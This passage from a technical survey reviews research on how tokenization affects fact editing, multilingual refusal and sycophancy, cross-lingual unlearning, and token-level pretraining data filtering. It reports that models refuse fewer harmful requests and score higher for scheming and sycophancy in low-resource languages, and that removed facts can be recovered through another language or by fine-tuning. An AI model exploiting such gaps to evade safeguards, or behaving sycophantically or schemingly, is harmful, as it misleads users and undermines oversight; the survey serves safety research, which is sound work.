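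The evidence for the last token is stronger. Park and Jo found that it was the best place to edit even in diffusion models, where every token of a name can draw on all the others. The first token also worked well in those models, and edits after the name worked much worse. The best layers to edit overlapped only partly with those that tracing identified, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

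A successful edit at the last token of a name doesn't prove that the model stored the fact there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example where the best possible edits at random locations changed a model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. A developer whose edit succeeds therefore can't conclude that the old fact is gone from the model.

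## Unequal segmentation across languages, refusal and forgetting

An edit that works for one spelling of a name can fail for another, and translating a text changes almost all of its tokens. Tokenizers also split some languages into much smaller pieces than others. Models often refuse fewer harmful requests in the languages split into smaller pieces, and a fact that developers remove in one language can survive in another. The tokenizer may contribute to both problems, but these languages usually also have less training data, so the causes are hard to separate.

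### How large the gaps are

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content, as Serval (2026) reports in *The Invisible Language Tax*. Companies charge for their models by the token, so speakers of these languages also pay more for the same request, a consequence that Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*

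Serval repeated the measurement with current tokenizers, using English news and professional translations of it. The table shows how many tokens each translation takes per token of the English original.

| Language | Gemma 3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Qwen3 | Llama 3 | Mistral (Tekken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.09 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
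| Hindi | 1.34 | 1.61 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 2.63 | 1.84 |
| Tahitian | 2.22 | 2.08 | 2.36 | 2.34 | 2.35 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 2.43 | 3.24 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 8.50 | 14.32 |

The tokenizer accounts for only part of the gap. The French translation has 1.18 times as many characters as the English text, and GPT-5's tokenizer uses 1.15 times as many tokens per character for French as for English, so the French text takes about 1.36 times as many tokens. A tokenizer can also have a low ratio because it splits English into more tokens. The tokenizer of recent Claude models has a French ratio of 1.45, lower than Llama 3's, but it uses about 84,000 tokens for the English text, compared with 52,000–54,000 for the others.

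A language's script can greatly affect how many tokens it needs. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compares tokens per word in 20 African languages with English. On GPT-5's tokenizer, the median language had 1.88 times as many as English, Amharic in the Ethiopic script had 7.4 times as many, and Bambara in the N'Ko script had 8.92 times as many. Serval measured Bambara in Latin script, on a different text, and found that it needed only about twice as many tokens as English. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a narrower range within Europe, from about 1.2 tokens per word in English to 3.1 in Greek and Maltese.

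Tahitian has very little text online, but its ratio is far below Khmer's on most tokenizers because it uses Latin letters. Languages like this, with little training data but only moderate fragmentation, help separate the effects of the two.

### Two explanations for weaker safety

According to the fragmentation hypothesis, small pieces make it harder for a model to recognise a harmful request. The early layers have more pieces to combine, and if they combine them badly, the result may not trigger the refusals that the model learned mostly from English. This is plausible because safety training is less effective on English text with an unusual segmentation, and Ghosh and Jyothi found across 27 languages that unusual segmentations reduce accuracy most where fertility is high.

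The rival explanation is that the model has seen too little of the language, both in pretraining and in safety training. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) suggests this as a reason why models scored higher for scheming in low-resource languages, meaning those with little training text. (It also mentions that translation may have changed the tone of the instructions.)

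Fragmentation and scarce training data would both produce a correlation between fertility and unsafe behaviour. BPE merges whatever is frequent in its corpus, so a language that is rare there gets few merges and high fertility. If the language is also rare in the model's training data, the correlation will appear even if fragmentation itself does no harm.

### Sycophancy in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim for fragmentation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. The researchers wrote prompts on 33 topics, from food to illegal activities, in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. Each prompt came with two fixed answers, one that agrees and one that declines or disagrees. They translated the prompts and answers into 37 other languages and measured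 how often each model gave the agreeing answer the higher score.

They classed 19 of the languages as high-resource, 14 as low-resource, and five as zero-shot because instruction tuning hardly covers them (Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia).

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
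| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues found that fertility correlated strongly with sycophancy in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, did about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, which the researchers attribute to tokenizers that handle Indian scripts efficiently. They argue that fertility rises steeply and sycophancy returns in languages such as Khmer, and they call this causal evidence.

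### Testing the causal claim

The study doesn't separate the effects of fertility from those of training data. Its regression predicts each language's sycophancy rate from resource group, language family and script, but leaves out fertility, which is tested only in a separate correlation. Resource group is also a crude measure of training data, with only three levels.

Adding family and script to the regression raised the share of variance it explained by 18 to 31 percentage points. However, the 38 languages belong to 10 families and use 18 scripts, and 13 of those scripts are used by only one language in the sample. If every script has its own term, the regression can fit those 13 languages exactly, whatever the reason for their scores, so the estimated effect of the Khmer script, for example, would just reflect the score for Khmer.

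Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M don't provide a clean test either, because their developers also trained them on more data in the languages where they do well. Serval's figures also contradict the claim about Khmer. Gemma 3 needs 2.43 times as many tokens for Khmer as for English, the lowest ratio among the six tokenizers in the table and well below Qwen3's ratio for Hindi. Llama 3's tokenizer needs 8.50 times as many, but Llama's sycophancy rose less from the high-resource group to the zero-shot group, by 11.1 points compared with 13.1 for Gemma 3. These are group averages and the models differ in many ways, but if fertility alone explained the increases, Llama's would be larger.

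Shah and colleagues' measure of fertility is also a problem because it relies on spaces to separate words. Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between all words, so the measure treats whole phrases as single words and comes out too high. The same happens with Thai, Chinese and Japanese in the high-resource group.

### A score averaged per token

The sycophancy score may itself depend on fertility, because it is the log-probability of the whole answer divided by the number of tokens. TOFU's answer probability is also normalized by length.

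If the tokenizer increases both answers' token counts by the same factor and their total probabilities don't change, the comparison gives the same result. The result can change if one answer gains more tokens than the other, or if its extra tokens are easier to predict. The invented example below starts with two 20-word answers.

| Case | Agreeing answer | Declining answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
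| One token per word | −30 / 20 = −1.50 | −28 / 20 = −1.40 | Declining |
| Three tokens per word, same totals | −30 / 60 = −0.50 | −28 / 60 = −0.47 | Declining |
| 60 and 50 tokens, same totals | −30 / 60 = −0.50 | −28 / 50 = −0.56 | Agreeing |
| Three tokens per word, later pieces easier in the agreeing answer | −30.8 / 60 = −0.51 | −32 / 60 = −0.53 | Agreeing |

In the last row, each of the 40 later pieces has a loss of 0.02 in the agreeing answer and 0.1 in the declining one. This is realistic because agreeing answers tend to repeat more of the prompt's wording. For example, when a user who has started the carnivore diet asks whether plants are mostly toxic, the agreeing answer repeats both "carnivore diet" and "toxic". Once a model starts copying a word from the prompt, the word's remaining pieces are almost certain. Splitting words into more pieces therefore adds more of these easy tokens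 to the average.

This could make a model look more sycophantic in languages that the tokenizer splits more finely, even if it treated the user's opinion the same way in every language. For Qwen2.5, the gap between the high-resource and zero-shot groups was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 on neutral ones such as food and entertainment, which hints at a general cause. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on dangerous topics in these languages. But a measurement effect, or the model's general weakness in these languages, would also produce similar gaps on all topics.

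The researchers could check this by comparing total log-probabilities or by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. To test the causal claim, they would need models that differ only in the tokenizer, like the 14 in TokSuite, and would have to give them all the same safety training.

### Harmful requests that models recognise but don't refuse

Studies of refusal avoid the scoring problem because the models write their own answers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they could mostly still follow instructions there.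 Commercial models may do better. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that translation alone rarely led models of the GPT-4o generation to give harmful answers.

Aziz and colleagues then tested whether the models had recognised the requests as harmful. They took the hidden state $h(x)$ at the last token of each prompt and averaged it over harmful prompts ($\mu_H$) and harmless ones ($\mu_N$) in ten high-resource languages. The difference gives a direction, and each new prompt gets a score along it:

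$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

This direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 for most of them, including several where the model seldom refused. However, harmful prompts scored lower in these languages than in high-resource ones. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 5. Harmful prompts score about 8 in English and 4 in Khmer, while harmless prompts score about 2 in English and 1 in Khmer. A probe with its own threshold for Khmer could separate harmful from harmless Khmer prompts, but the model would refuse none of them.

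*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also found that probes could usually detect harmfulness where refusal failed, except in the languages with the least training data. For Yoruba and Zulu, probes on the late layers performed close to chance. Aziz and colleagues found a usable signal for Yoruba, but they probed a layer nearer the middle of the network.

The model must therefore combine even small pieces well enough to represent that a request is harmful. For most of these languages, this rules out the strongest version of the fragmentation hypothesis, in which the meaning is lost before the model can act on it. Fragmentation could still weaken the signal below the threshold, but so could a lack of training data. Yoruba and Zulu are evidence for the second explanation because they use Latin script, which tokenizers split less finely than scripts such as Ethiopic.

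Gemma 2's refusal rate fits the fragmentation hypothesis better. The model has the largest vocabulary of the three and refused 70.3% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with 32.5% for Llama 3.1 and 28.8% for Qwen2.5. But it also refused the most in high-resource languages, so the difference may instead be due to more thorough safety training.

Safety can improve without a new tokenizer. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the hidden states and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. They then used it to decide when to strengthen or weaken the harmfulness direction. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 points to 54.5.

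### Refusal directions across languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a direction that controls refusal in one language mostly works in others too, whether it is computed from English, German, Chinese or Thai. These four languages use three different scripts and have few tokens in common. A direction that depended on particular tokens should fail in a language with a different script, so the result suggests that the direction represents the meaning of a request.

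*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to three languages written in Cyrillic, using one model and therefore one tokenizer. Without any intervention, Qwen2.5 14B complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The shared script can't explain this difference, but fertility might, because Belarusian is close to Russian and may share many of its tokens.

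Differences in data coverage fit the results well. On a scale of language resources from 0 to 5, English is at 5, Belarusian at 3, Yoruba at 2, and Bashkir and Tajik at 1. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and 61.5% in Yoruba, and compliance rose at every step down the scale. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just five languages.

Ivanova then added the English refusal direction to the model's hidden states. Compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had almost no useful effect in either language. She concludes that such directions are too weak or noisy to control refusal in any language, but this slightly overstates the result, because the Tajik direction had a clear effect in Belarusian.

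Harmful and harmless prompts also formed much less distinct clusters in Bashkir and Tajik than in English. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Aziz and colleagues. Two groups can overlap when all the numbers in a hidden state count equally and still be separable along one well-chosen direction, especially one learned from languages with more data.

*IndicSafe* (2026) argues that script coverage doesn't explain differences in safety between 12 South Asian languages, because two multilingual tokenizers could encode all of its prompts without any unknown characters. This evidence is weak because the tokenizers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, which aren't among the chat models in the paper's results. Also, a tokenizer with byte fallback never produces an unknown character, even when it splits the text into many small pieces.

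### Unlearning in one language and asking in another

A person who asks for their data to be removed presumably wants it gone in every language. Four papers from 2026 examine whether unlearning data in one language also removes it in others, but two of them use the same experiments.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU, the test with invented authors, into four languages chosen to separate script from language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. They taught Qwen2.5 7B the facts in one language, then trained it in one language to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of the invented authors, and asked about those two in all five languages.

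The model usually scored low on questions in languages other than the one it learned the facts in. After learning in English, for example, it scored 93 in English but only 10 to 15 in the others. Scores that low have little room to drop, so the table shows only questions in the language of learning. The last five columns give the change in score after unlearning in each language.

| Learned and asked in | Score before | English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
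|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Unlearning worked well in the language where the researchers applied it and much less well in others. Script seems to matter more than language family. Unlearning in English removed 55 points in Turkish but only 10 in Russian. Xiang and colleagues write that transfer is strongest between languages that share both script and family, but unlearning in English removed fewer points in German (41) than in Turkish. Facts learned in Turkish may just be easier to suppress, since unlearning in Russian or Chinese also removed 16 or 17 points in Turkish. Even so, unlearning in English or German, which use the same script as Turkish, removed more.

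Transfer is also asymmetric. Unlearning in English removed 55 points in Turkish, while unlearning in Turkish removed only 16 in English, with a wide margin of error (±13). The researchers suggest that languages with more pretraining data transfer better because the model's internal representations are organised around them. English fits this explanation, but Chinese does not, because unlearning in Chinese had little effect on most other languages.

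### Changing only the script

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of script by testing Hindi and Chinese in both their usual scripts and Latin letters. Most methods failed to make models forget outside the language used for unlearning. The exception was Lizzo and Heck's own method, UNLEARN, which finds the directions in the weights that encode the facts and removes them.

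The researchers counted forgetting as successful if TOFU's forget quality, a p-value, was above 0.1. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 reached 0.197 in Spanish, 0.249 in Italian and 0.174 in romanized Hindi, but only 0.040 in Hindi's own script. Aya 23, a multilingual model, reached 0.153 in romanized Chinese and 0.046 in Chinese characters. These p-values don't measure how much a model has forgotten, and a small difference can decide whether a result passes. But in both Hindi and Chinese, forget quality was higher for romanized text than for the native script.

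Lizzo and Heck (2026) returned to these results in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* and added checks of the translations. Bilingual reviewers approved at least 93% of the examples in every version, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the failures. Lizzo and Heck argue that passing a test in one language shouldn't count as proof of privacy when a question in another script can still bring out the fact.

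### When forgetting spreads too far

Shao, Jin and colleagues (*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, 2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about recent events in ten languages at once, then made it unlearn some of them in one language. They paired each fact to be unlearned with a similar one the model should keep. For example, a fact about Hurricane Helene might be paired with one about Hurricane Milton. They scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by how closely the wording matched the right answer.

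This study also found a strong asymmetry between languages. Using a method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English, but unlearning in English left a score of only 0.009 in Bengali.

With plain gradient ascent, unlearning in Japanese removed the facts from all ten languages as completely as unlearning in English did. But gradient ascent also destroyed the facts that the model should have kept. In the language used for unlearning, the average score fell to 0.019 for the forgotten facts and 0.020 for the retained ones. A model that can no longer answer anything will appear to have forgotten the facts in every language, so this result is not good evidence that meaning is shared between languages with different scripts, such as Japanese and English.

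Negative preference optimization did less damage, but the same problem appears in the other nine languages, where the average score fell from 0.77 to 0.11 for the forgotten facts and from 0.76 to 0.39 for the retained ones. The drop for retained facts was more than half as large as the drop for forgotten facts, so much of the apparent transfer wasn't specific to the facts being unlearned. In the language used for unlearning, the retained facts kept a score of 0.74. The retain set was only in that language, which probably explains why it protected so little in the others. Xiang and colleagues saw very little change in their retained facts, but they removed only two authors.

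### Shared tokens or shared meaning

Turkish, German and English share many tokens because they share an alphabet. The names in TOFU probably add to this overlap, since a translator can leave an invented author's name unchanged in German or Turkish but usually has to respell it in Russian or Chinese. When the model learns to answer "I don't know" to an English question, it may partly learn to associate that answer with the tokens of the name. A Turkish question with the same tokens would then trigger the same answer. This would explain the strong transfer to Turkish and to romanized Hindi.

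But shared tokens can't explain everything. When Xiang and colleagues asked the model questions in Chinese about facts it had learned in English, telling it to answer in English raised its score by 29 points. The model could evidently retrieve many of the facts from a Chinese question but couldn't express them in Chinese. Across language pairs, unlearning tended to transfer more strongly where this kind of instruction raised scores more (a correlation of 0.50).

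Lizzo and Heck found further evidence that languages share meaning in the model's weights. When they removed the directions shared by all the languages, the model forgot the facts in every language and kept most of its other abilities. Removing the directions specific to one language mainly affected that language. Their method also transferred better to Hindi in its own script from romanized Hindi than from English, so sharing a language helps even when the script differs.

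Token overlap and similarity in meaning between two languages are the same in both directions, so neither explains the asymmetry on its own. Something else must differ between the directions, such as how much the model relies on each language internally or how firmly it learned the facts in each one.

None of these studies measured how many tokens the languages share or segmented the same text in different ways. A simple test would be to write an author's name in Latin letters inside a Russian question. If unlearning in English then transferred much better to the Russian question, the tokens of the name would be the likely reason. Segmenting a Turkish question letter by letter would test the same idea by removing the shared tokens but keeping the meaning.

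Unlearning also doesn't necessarily remove meaning that languages share. Xiang and colleagues found that it barely changed the similarity between different languages' hidden states in the early and middle layers. Most of the change came in the late layers, where the model prepares its answer. They recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 by reversing a change measured on English questions about other authors. This correction also helped in other languages. The percentages are upper limits because the researchers tuned the correction's strength on the forgotten facts.

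Unlearning in several languages at once works better. When Lizzo and Heck applied unlearning in every language except one, forgetting in the remaining language improved in every case. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that the retain set should also cover several languages.

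## Filtering training data token by token

Unlearning and fact editing change a model after it has learned something, and the old knowledge often comes back. Developers can also filter out unwanted text before training, so that the model never learns it. Most filters keep or drop whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered token by token.

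Researchers tried to keep models ignorant of medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that overlaps with useful science, and they defined it to include symptoms, treatments and virology, but not psychology or public health. The models were trained on educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, and about 77% of these documents contained at least one medical token. A document filter flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Dropping whole documents therefore wastes useful text and still leaves medical tokens in the rest.

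### From features to labelled phrases

To train a token classifier, the researchers needed examples with a label on every token. They produced these labels with a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, in three steps:

1. **Choose features.** One language model described each of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features in words, and another picked out the medical descriptions. After the researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
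2. **Mark the clearest tokens.** A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features have activations four or more standard deviations above their mean. One feature isn't enough, because biochemistry terms often activate a general health feature.
3. **Spread to neighbours.** A token next to a marked one also counts as medical if any of the 600 features is active there at all. This step repeats until nothing changes.

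The third step is meant to mark whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Suppose only "catheter" passes the strict test, and "insert" and "the" each have one weakly active medical feature. The first round of spreading marks "the", and the second marks "insert". If no medical feature were active at "the", the spreading would stop there and "insert" would stay unmarked.

### Carrying the labels to another tokenizer

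These labels belong to Gemma's tokens, but Rathi and Radford trained their own models with a different tokenizer, OpenAI's cl100k_base. The two tokenizers often cut a word in different places, so a new token can cover both marked and unmarked text. In that case, the whole new token is marked. If $C(t)$ is the set of characters that token $t$ covers and $y_t$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 otherwise, the new token $u$ gets the label

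$$y'_u = \max_{t\,:\;C(t)\,\cap\,C(u)\,\neq\,\varnothing} y_t$$

Take "leishmaniasis", a disease that sand flies transmit. The splits and labels below are invented to show the rule.

| Tokenizer | Pieces | Marked as medical | Letters marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | leish, mania, sis | mania, sis | 8 of 13 |
| New tokenizer | le, ishman, iasis | ishman, iasis | 11 of 13 |

The new token "ishman" contains "ish" from the unmarked piece "leish" and "man" from a marked piece, so the rule marks the whole token. The new token "le" overlaps only with "leish", so it stays unmarked.

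A transfer under this rule can add marked text but never remove any. Transferring the new labels back to Gemma's tokens would mark the whole word, because "leish" overlaps with "ishman". The rule suits a filter that should miss as little as possible. The longer the new tokens are, the more harmless text the transfer can mark. In a vocabulary that allows merges across spaces, marking one word could also mark neighbouring words in the same token.

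The example leaves the first piece, "leish", unmarked because the medical features may be inactive there, before Gemma has read the rest of the word. If a filter used these labels, the model would then still learn to begin the word but not to finish it. Entropy-guided unlearning has the opposite bias because it puts most of its weight on the first piece of a name.

### A small classifier that reads in both directions

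Running a model with 9 billion parameters over the entire training text would take too much compute. The researchers instead used the model to label 128,000 documents, then used 8.2 million of those documents' tokens, half of them medical, to train a classifier that needs much less compute.

The classifier combines two small language models, one that reads from left to right and one that reads from right to left. A linear probe takes both models' hidden states at each token and predicts whether the token is medical. Reading in both directions matters for a word like "virus", which can belong to medicine or computer security depending on what comes before or after it. It should also help with the first pieces of names, because the right-to-left model has already read the rest of the word when it reaches "le". But if the labels consistently fail to mark first pieces as medical, the probe may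 learn to miss them too.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked tokens that are medical) with recall (the share of medical tokens that are marked). The final classifier, built from models of 224 million parameters, scored 0.894 on web pages. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812.

Labels for single tokens were useful but not essential. When the researchers gave every token the label of its sentence or document and trained the probe on those labels, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. The probe apparently learns from many examples which tokens make a document medical.

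### Masking and removal

Rathi and Radford tested two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model still reads the marked tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. If $m_i$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 otherwise, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i (1-m_i)\,\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Removal also replaces each marked token in the input with a placeholder. If "inserted the catheter" is marked in "The nurse inserted the catheter and washed her hands", a model trained with masking can still use "catheter" to predict "washed", so it may learn something about catheters from the words around them. Under removal, the input has only placeholders there, but the remaining text is less coherent.

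The choice between masking and removal also affects how token embeddings are trained. Under masking, the input embedding of "catheter" still changes during training because the model uses it to predict later words. Under removal, a token that occurs only in marked text never reaches the model, so its embedding is as poorly trained as those of many glitch tokens.

### What 7,000-fold means

The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. They measured each filtered model's loss on medical articles, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

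$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}, \qquad L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C_{\text{unfiltered}}) = L_{\text{filtered}}(C_{\text{filtered}})$$

The largest models trained with token removal used over 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered model would need to match them on medical text. With document filtering, this slowdown was about 30-fold. Both types of filtering became more effective as models grew.

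The losses differ by much less than these factors suggest, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise it by 56% and a 30-fold slowdown by 19%. The 7,000-fold figure is also uncertain. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this setup, so the largest model used only about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. If the unfiltered models covered the same range of sizes, the researchers had to extend their trend line below the smallest model to get a factor of 7,000.

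Measuring loss on medical text also favours masking, because masking acts directly on the tokens being scored. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions as well. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. On common health questions, token-filtered models gave correct answers 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model (the paper gives both figures). One token-filtered model said botulism was caused by bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document filtering had a weaker effect on these answers.

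### The cost to biology

A filter can always remove more medical content by removing more text, so a fair comparison also has to measure how much other knowledge the model loses. The researchers trained models with 521 million parameters on text after filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens. At the same loss on medical articles, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology articles than models trained with document filtering.

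The largest token-filtered models still did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice biology questions, but about as well on other sciences and non-science subjects.

When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter marks more tokens can compensate for a weak classifier, but it also raises the loss on other subjects. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

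### Resistance to later fine-tuning

Anyone who can download a model's weights can try to teach it the subject that was filtered out. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models on medical articles until the loss matched the unfiltered model's. They did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then been treated with RMU, an unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, matching the unfiltered model's loss took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking and 13 times as much after removal.

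RMU started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but most of its effect disappeared within a few steps. A high loss right after unlearning is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge is gone. The gap between masking and removal suggests that models learn something from medical words that appear only as context.

Relative to the compute used for pretraining, all the methods became easier to undo as models got larger, and this happened faster for RMU than for filtering.

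### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A model that has never learned a subject may still try to answer questions about it, so developers may want it to refuse. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity, so filtering might make refusal harder to teach.

The researchers trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

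Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered models learn to distinguish tokens they trained on from tokens they didn't. This would explain why removal, which hides medical tokens completely, worked better than masking. A lack of medical knowledge explains the difference less well, since the masked model also did badly on medical questions. Models can't use the same distinction to recognize toxic text, because toxic words also occur in harmless sentences.

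If this explanation is right, these models should be poor at telling one unseen subject from another. The researchers found support for this by training linear probes on the hidden states of models with 61 million parameters. Probes on token-filtered models separated medical from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filters out several subjects may therefore be unable to train the model to refuse one and discuss another.

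"Unseen" must sometimes refer to a combination of tokens rather than a single vocabulary entry. A rare drug name, for example, may consist of pieces that the model has learned well from other words. If the explanation is right, refusal training should work best on questions whose medical terms have their own entries. Rathi and Radford's results don't separate these terms from those split into several tokens.

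### A proxy subject, small models and labels for knowledge

Dangerous knowledge may be harder to separate from the harmless material around it than medicine, which is a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary. There is some evidence from real hazards, but only for filtering whole documents. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline and preserved useful abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

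The models were also small. Filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats it as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

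A more basic limit is that the classifier detects text about medicine, which may differ from the text that makes a model better at medicine. A statistics lesson could help a model interpret clinical trials without containing any medical terms. Rathi and Radford propose filtering text by its measured influence on a capability, but that influence is hard to estimate reliably. The forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing the 10% of fine-tuning documents with the highest estimated influence on a behaviour worked no better than removing documents at random. The result may not apply to pretraining.

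### Document filtering with a keyword blocklist

A much simpler filter can have a large effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers and kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection that also included general biology. This left 6,178 terms.

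The stronger version of the filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put some back. On biothreat questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone, accuracy fell from 43.2% without filtering to 34.7% with the strong filter and 33.9% with the weaker one. Random guessing gives 25%. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general ability. They also withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood.

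The blocklist searches for strings, so the tokenizer doesn't affect which documents it flags. But it doesn't account for how a document uses a term. In the researchers' tests, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Even when combined with a classifier, it dropped an article about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a page about a cancelled basketball tournament.

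These results can't be ranked against those for token filtering because the models, subjects and tests differ. Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with a document classifier, not a blocklist.

Neither kind of filter stops a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer biothreat questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

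### Gradient routing

Gradient routing keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. Developers can then delete those weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that sets aside a small group of weights $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ in every layer and leaves the rest as $\theta_{\text{retain}}$:

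1. On text labelled as unwanted, the model uses all its weights, but training changes only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$.
2. On some of the text labelled as harmless, the model runs with $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ set to zero, so that it learns to do without those weights.
3. On all other text, training proceeds normally.
4. After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero permanently.

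The method differs most from filtering in its third step. If a filter misses an unwanted document, the model learns from it as usual. With gradient routing, the reserved weights already handle the subject, so they also store much of what the model learns from the missed document. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage from unlabelled text by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Larger models leaked less, but this model was the largest tested.

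They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, using one label per article. At the same loss on other subjects, the model had a higher loss on biology than models trained on filtered articles. The method had a compute penalty of 5–6%. Relearning biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 after RMU. It also took 350 steps after a strict filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology.

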